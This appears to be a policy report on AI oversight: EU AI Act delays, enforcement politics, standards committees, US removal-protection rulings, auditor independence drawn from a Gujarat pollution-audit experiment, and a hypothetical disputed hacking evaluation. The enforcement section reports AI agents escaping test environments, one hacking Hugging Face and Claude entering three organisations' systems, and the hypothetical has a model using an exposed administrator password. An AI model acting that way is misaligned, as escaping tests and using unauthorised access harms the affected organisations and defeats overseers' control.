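In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause.

Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause in June, and in November France and Germany jointly proposed a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Supporters of lighter rules relied on a report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. He warned that excessive regulation could hold back EU companies (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

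The US government objected more broadly. Vice President JD Vance criticised heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Bloomberg reported that American diplomats had pressed the Commission that spring over the draft code of practice. In August, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus on AI", a law to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Five days later Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, visited Brussels and linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. His offer came too late to have prompted the proposal, although the earlier threats may have influenced it. Later, 21 of the 27 member states sent in comments or drafting suggestions on one compromise text, according to the Council of the EU's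 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The EU's choice of which rules to delay suggests that European companies and governments had more influence on the omnibus than Washington did. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers. It did not delay the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American developers.

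### The new dates

The European Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the member governments on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains these dates:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
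| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also softened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI; they only have to take measures that support it. AI in machinery moved out of most of the Act and into the separate rules for machines. But the omnibus also added a fairly strict ban on sexual images.

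### Whether duties should wait for standards

The EU said it delayed the rules because late standards, and late preparations by national authorities, had made compliance more expensive than expected. That reason is sound, though limited. If the rules had applied in August 2026, Maple would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and officials in different countries might have guessed differently. An official who disliked Maple could have failed it more easily. Abdu and Jacobs also want agreed standards to come before evaluations.

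But the Act's duties never depended on standards, and Maple could have tested its software without one. While companies wait for clearer instructions, the Act does not protect people whom a faulty system rejects for a job or a loan.

Some of that protection may never take effect, because a system already on sale when the rules begin only has to meet them if its provider significantly changes the design. The delay gives companies 16 more months to launch hiring or credit software that may stay exempt for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

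The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications." The Act allows this when suitable standards are missing, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page. That might have avoided some of the delay, but it would have put officials in charge of technical details that the Act normally leaves to experts, and the officials might not have worked any faster.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly give the EU more time.

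According to the trade association Leaseurope, the Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start a set period after the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which is an improvement because companies with staff on the drafting committee could otherwise have delayed their own duties by working slowly. The schedule is still tight. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and approval takes about three months, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have until December to apply it.

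### Whether a political body can enforce technically

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. National governments nominate the Commission's members, and the European Parliament confirms them. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it could treat an American company leniently to avoid a tariff, or pursue a case against the company to look firm. An independent agency would have fewer political reasons to do either.

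Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU courts have used similar powers to cancel a €1.06 billion competition fine against the chipmaker Intel, but that case ended only in 2024, 15 years after the Commission imposed the fine.

The omnibus adds more safeguards for cases about AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The company may see much of the AI Office's file, but not the office's internal documents or its letters to national authorities. The office must publish its decisions and name the parties. It can make a company's promises binding, and may then reopen the case only if the facts change, the company breaks its promises or the information it provided proves wrong. By contrast, Lutnick's terms for Anthropic after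 the export order offered no hearing or appeal.

None of this forces the Commission to open a case, so politics can most easily affect whom it investigates and when. An office without enough engineers also has to rely on companies' own documents. Lawmakers wrote in the omnibus that the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, but that passage does not set a budget.

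### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The cases concern AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, before the American accord. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude entered three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

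The investigations had not opened by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that they could begin that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Commission could punish a laboratory accident. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

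Each reading has some support. Lawmakers wanted companies to test dangerous abilities freely, and a company that fears a fine may test less or disclose less. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that limit may apply here because Hugging Face was a real company. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale in the EU, since their developers would then have had duties to manage the risks. A court can decide these questions without ruling on anyone's motives.

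So far, the Commission's conduct looks fairly technical. It has a specific event to investigate and asked for evidence before opening a case. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The fact that both possible targets, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American is weak evidence of bias, because American companies make most of the leading models. Comparing them with other companies that had similar accidents would be more informative. Meta has disclosed an incident too, so if the Commission investigates only these two, it should explain how Meta's case differed. It should also explain any decision to drop the cases, particularly if it drops them during trade talks.

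### Who has a say in the criteria

The main complaint about fairness is that industry has too many seats on the standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted JTC 21's members in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford, and this imbalance creates a risk of regulatory capture.

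To find out whether industry weakened a standard, someone would have to compare successive drafts and see who asked for each change. A headcount does not show that the standards are weak, since companies often disagree with each other. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and expects it to bring stronger safeguards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration, has examined how open and inclusive the process is. On 27 November she asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

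The four questions have different answers for the Act's two routes. For general-purpose models, the EU published the duties, the training threshold and the code before enforcement began. For high-risk systems, most of the criteria are still drafts. Standards bodies normally charge for finished standards. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case mainly about toy safety, that the public has an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law.

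EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work. It does not measure an AI system directly, so a well-organised provider can still sell an inaccurate product. The planned standards on accuracy and robustness could come closer to testing the system if they specify how to measure errors.

The same standards apply to every provider, but small firms had less say in them and will find them harder to follow. A provider can challenge a fine in court, but an applicant rejected by Maple's software has no comparable way to challenge the standard applied to it.

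In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four and making it easier for smaller firms to take part. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute. That could bring in expertise that CEN and CENELEC lack, but large technology companies may dominate some of the other organisations too.

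## Safeguards for technical and predictable testing

Most proposals for keeping AI testing technical borrow from older fields such as car safety, accounting and pollution control. They would fix criteria in advance, divide the work, protect the testers, publish the results and let companies appeal. Researchers have seldom tested such rules in controlled experiments. The main exception is an experiment on factories in India, in which four economists tested rules about who chooses and pays an auditor.

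### Criteria published before use

If a government publishes its test method and pass mark before it sees any scores, officials can't change the mark to fail one company or spare another. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, did something similar when it committed to a set of benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro.

California has put a limited version into law. The law (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI models. The criteria determine who may call themselves a verifier but don't set a pass mark for models, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

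The usual objection to fixed criteria is that they age quickly. A hacking test that separates strong models from weak ones in January may be too easy by December. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verifiers. He told ISE Magazine, in *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, that verifiers can keep up with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". California also requires its agency to review the criteria regularly. Freedman's argument is plausible, but the state has yet to show how well the system works. If every verifier uses its own test, a developer can look for the easiest one, and nobody can compare the results.

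Dated editions of the test would let officials raise the standard often without changing it for a model already being tested. A standards body could publish a new edition every six months, and laboratories would test each model against the edition in force when the company submitted it. However, scores from different editions would be harder to compare. Officials would also need an emergency exception for unforeseen dangers, and they could abuse it unless they had to justify each use in writing.

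### Separate bodies to set, test and decide

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three separate entities. A government can also separate the final decision from the testing. A laboratory that only runs the test has less reason to care whether a model passes.

The Federation of American Scientists applied this idea to the classified hacking test, proposing that federally funded research centres act as assessors and that the criteria for trusted partners be published. It compared the division of work to FedRAMP, the government's procedure for authorising cloud services, in which government agencies also make the final decision. The centres' agreements with the government restrict their outside work, which helps keep them independent of AI developers.

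The federation considers the extra cost manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. But separating the testers from the officials who decide doesn't protect those officials from political pressure. In the JEDI inquiry, investigators cleared the people who scored the bids but could not establish whether the White House had influenced their superiors.

### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

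Testers who can lose their jobs over an unwelcome result have a reason to soften it. Congress has traditionally dealt with this pressure by letting the president remove certain officials only for good cause, but the Supreme Court has now largely barred that protection for the heads of regulatory agencies.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling her her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues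 companies.

Congress therefore probably can't stop the president from dismissing the leaders of an AI regulator that fines or licenses companies. It may still be able to protect the leaders of a body with fewer powers. The Court distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier ruling had treated as helping Congress make laws. There is a fair case that a laboratory that only tests models and reports its findings falls into the second group, especially if it reports to Congress. The case is weaker for a centre inside the Commerce Department. It would be weaker still if Congress let that centre license auditors, so strengthening a testing centre may make it harder to protect.

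The ruling also leaves unclear whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal. The Commerce Secretary appoints and supervises CAISI's director, who is therefore probably either an "inferior officer" or an ordinary employee. Older rulings let Congress restrict the dismissal of inferior officers whom a department head appoints. In *Slaughter's Silence*, Bednar (2026) argues that the best reading of the new ruling leaves those restrictions intact. But he points out that the Court wrote broadly of the president's "subordinates" and, unlike in several earlier cases, did not reassure civil servants. A law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal might therefore not survive in court.

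On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the central bank, upholding job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's distinct history. A testing centre founded in 2023 has no comparable history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

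Congress can still use procedural rules to limit political influence on testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring Senate confirmation for more officials, a quorum, or more than a simple majority to act. For example, a testing board could have five members, no more than three from one party, and need four votes to change or withhold a laboratory's report. The president's party would then need at least one vote from outside the party to suppress a finding. But two members could also stop the board from correcting a faulty report, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can prevent an agency from acting quickly or at all.

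### Independence and democratic control

The Court's reasoning also contains the main argument against independent testers. If the president can't dismiss an expert, voters can't remove that expert by electing a new president. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the president "with those with whom he cannot work". An expert with a secure job can also be careless, stubborn or too close to the industry.

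This argument is strongest for officials who decide how much risk the public should accept. It is much weaker for the people who count how many hacking tasks a model completes, because an election can't change the count. But a measurement sometimes settles the decision. In the 1953 battery affair, for example, Commerce Secretary Weeks complained with some reason that the Post Office treated his bureau's findings as final.

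A reasonable compromise is to protect the measurement from political influence and leave the decision with elected officials and their appointees. They would set the threshold and could depart from a test result, as long as they did so openly and gave reasons, so that voters would know who was responsible. Regular outside reviews of the testers' work, like the National Academy of Sciences' 1953 review, could catch incompetence without giving politicians a say in individual results.

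Bednar argues that job protection benefits the public because staff who feel secure can tell their superiors unwelcome facts and report wrongdoing. He cites a survey in which 22.5% of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, compared with 72% in a 2024 survey. The two surveys may not be fully comparable, and Bednar attributes the fall in morale to the administration's earlier treatment of the civil service rather than to the ruling. Even so, an evaluator who expects retaliation is unlikely to insist on a finding that embarrasses the White House.

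### Money for several years

A government can also control a testing centre through its budget. The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's House draft, would authorise CAISI for three years, which would help the centre to plan but would not guarantee its funding. *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the centre's current appropriation at $15 million, compared with the $100 million a year in the draft.

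Fees from developers would reduce that dependence but make testers depend on the companies they test. If payment is voluntary, a large developer can stop paying after a bad result. A compulsory levy based on revenue would be safer because test results would not change the amount owed, but it would need a law, and companies would object to the cost.

### Publishing results without publishing the danger

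Illinois has gone furthest among the US states. A law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer must then publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may make redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and explain them as far as those concerns permit.

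The weakness is that the developer makes the redactions. No state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A developer could redact an embarrassing failure as a "trade secret", and officials might struggle to find out. Letting a reviewer with security clearance read the full report and restore passages would fix this at little cost.

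The details of an attack can't be tested in public, but a second laboratory can check a result without anyone publishing it. In the Indian experiment, independent teams repeated auditors' measurements, and at the end of the first year the regulator received only a summary of how accurate the auditors had been. Laboratories with security clearance could repeat classified hacking tests in the same way. The public would have to trust that the tests were repeated, but it would no longer depend on a single agency's word.

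### Reasons, notice and appeal

A company that receives a draft finding with written reasons can point out mistakes before anyone acts on them. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's belief that the company controlled models already in use. Written reasons also make it harder for officials to invent a better explanation later.

Carvão considers testing risky without a right of appeal. He also wants Congress to require public reports that leave out sensitive detail. His proposal rests on argument and has not been tried. The obvious drawback is delay. He quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks". A company might also appeal just to keep a dangerous model on sale. Short deadlines would limit both problems, and in an emergency officials could act first and hold the hearing within days.

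### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state required audit teams to have specified qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, and it barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

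The system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. So many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

The economists worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

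- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

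Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. They found that about 56% of readings met the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit, which looked plausible and attracted little attention.

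The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change. Auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extreme readings also contributed to the result, and capping the highest 1% or 0.5% of readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

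Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so they can't say exactly how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also expect the parts to depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

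### How far the experiment applies to AI

Its most useful lesson for AI is that accreditation alone does not keep auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors already had certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing their licences, and they still filed false reports. The same auditors became more honest when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work. A government that accredits AI laboratories but lets developers pick and pay them would be copying the part of Gujarat's system that failed. Under the White House accord of September 2026, developers will pick and pay their auditors.

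AI is harder to measure than smoke, however. Two teams with the same equipment should find similar amounts of sulphur dioxide in a chimney, but two skilled teams can get quite different results from the same AI model because one gives it better tools or more time. An AI audit and its backcheck might therefore differ even when both were done honestly. Paying a bonus for agreement could lead laboratories to copy each other's methods, so they would first need a shared testing procedure.

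Another problem is that only a few companies build the most advanced models and few laboratories can test them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and more than 30 audit firms. Assigning laboratories at random does little to ensure independence if two of the three available employ former staff of the developer. Gujarat's regulator also used its powers to penalize factories, and about 10% of those in the study had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before it began. Honest AI audits may have less effect on developers if there is no penalty behind them.

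The experiment also dealt with pressure from the companies under audit, not from the government. Random assignment could help against both, since it would stop an official from choosing a laboratory known to dislike a particular company. But this works only if officials don't control the draw, as in Gujarat, where the researchers ran it.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The evidence is good enough to justify trying independent assignment and random backchecks in AI, but not to predict that false reports would fall by 80%.

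### The clearinghouse and its rivals

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the design closest to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The federation argues that rulings such as *Slaughter* have exposed agencies to more partisan influence, so Congress should ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and if it exercised executive power, the president could probably dismiss its leaders. A loyal replacement could then change which auditors were accredited. Assigning auditors by a random draw that outsiders could verify would at least protect the individual assignments.

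Obernolte and Trahan prefer licensed private verifiers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. CAISI would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence for a material loss of independence or for obsolete methods. The sponsors expect private organisations to adapt faster than a federal regulator. They may be right, but verifiers would compete for business from the companies they judge, as Gujarat's auditors did.

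Under the draft, verifiers would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could ask for the same reports. This would help against political pressure, because a Commerce Secretary who wanted to ignore a bad finding about a friendly company would know that officials from both parties had a copy.

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps independent audits and varies a developer's duties with its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

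*Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), proposes giving industry a larger role through a "Dynamic Governance Model", in which government and companies write the standards together and a market of auditors checks compliance. This would bring in the companies' expertise, but it increases the danger of regulatory capture because the same industry would help write the standards and choose the auditors.

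The designs and state laws differ most in who controls the choice of assessor:

| Design | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation's clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | No, they opt in |
| Federation's research centres | The Defense Department | The government | No, the June order is voluntary |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer | Yes, if large |
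| Illinois law | The developer | Presumably the developer | Yes, if large, from 2028 |
| California law | The developer | The developer may pay market rates | No |

California bars any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a crude bribe, but a verifier can still hope that a lenient report will bring next year's contract. The clearinghouse is the only one of these designs that takes the choice of assessor away from the developer without giving it to a department that buys AI. Its main weakness is that the companies with the most to hide can stay out. Combining it with the compulsory audits in the House draft would address that. In a statement reported by CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally.

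### A disputed hacking result

Suppose Congress has adopted these safeguards, and a company called Larch wants to release a new model. A standards board has published the rules. A laboratory gives each model 100 hacking tasks from a secret bank. If the model solves at least 40%, selected defenders of critical infrastructure get it six weeks before the public. If the score is within five percentage points of that threshold, a second laboratory runs 300 new tasks, and the combined score is compared with the threshold instead.

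A clearinghouse randomly picks a laboratory with no ties to Larch. On day 10, the laboratory reports that the model solved 46 tasks, six points above the threshold, so the early-access rule applies. Larch and the official who will make the decision receive the same draft at the same time.

Larch objects that nine of the 46 successes are invalid because the laboratory left an administrator's password where the model could read it. A reviewer with security clearance and a fixed term studies the logs, finds that the password mattered in six tasks, and removes them. The score is now 40 out of 94, or 42.6%, which is close enough to the threshold to require a second test.

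The second laboratory finishes on day 25. The model has solved 132 of its 300 tasks, so the combined score is 172 out of 394, or 43.7%. A model whose true success rate was exactly 40% would score at least this high only about 7% of the time. Larch was right about the password, but its model still scores above the threshold.

On day 28 the official applies the six-week rule. She publishes her reasons, the scores from both laboratories, and the reviewer's finding about the password. She withholds the test tasks and a software flaw the model found, which the software's maker has not yet fixed. Larch has lost four weeks, and the government has paid for two tests and a review.

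If the official resents Larch's chief executive for criticising the president, she has few ways to act on it here. She can't change the threshold or choose the laboratory. She could order a twelve-week delay, but she would have to explain in writing why a rival's model with a score of 47% had waited only six, and Larch could appeal. If the chief executive were instead a donor and the official waived the delay, the rival could read her reasons and challenge them. These safeguards would not stop another department from refusing Larch an export licence.
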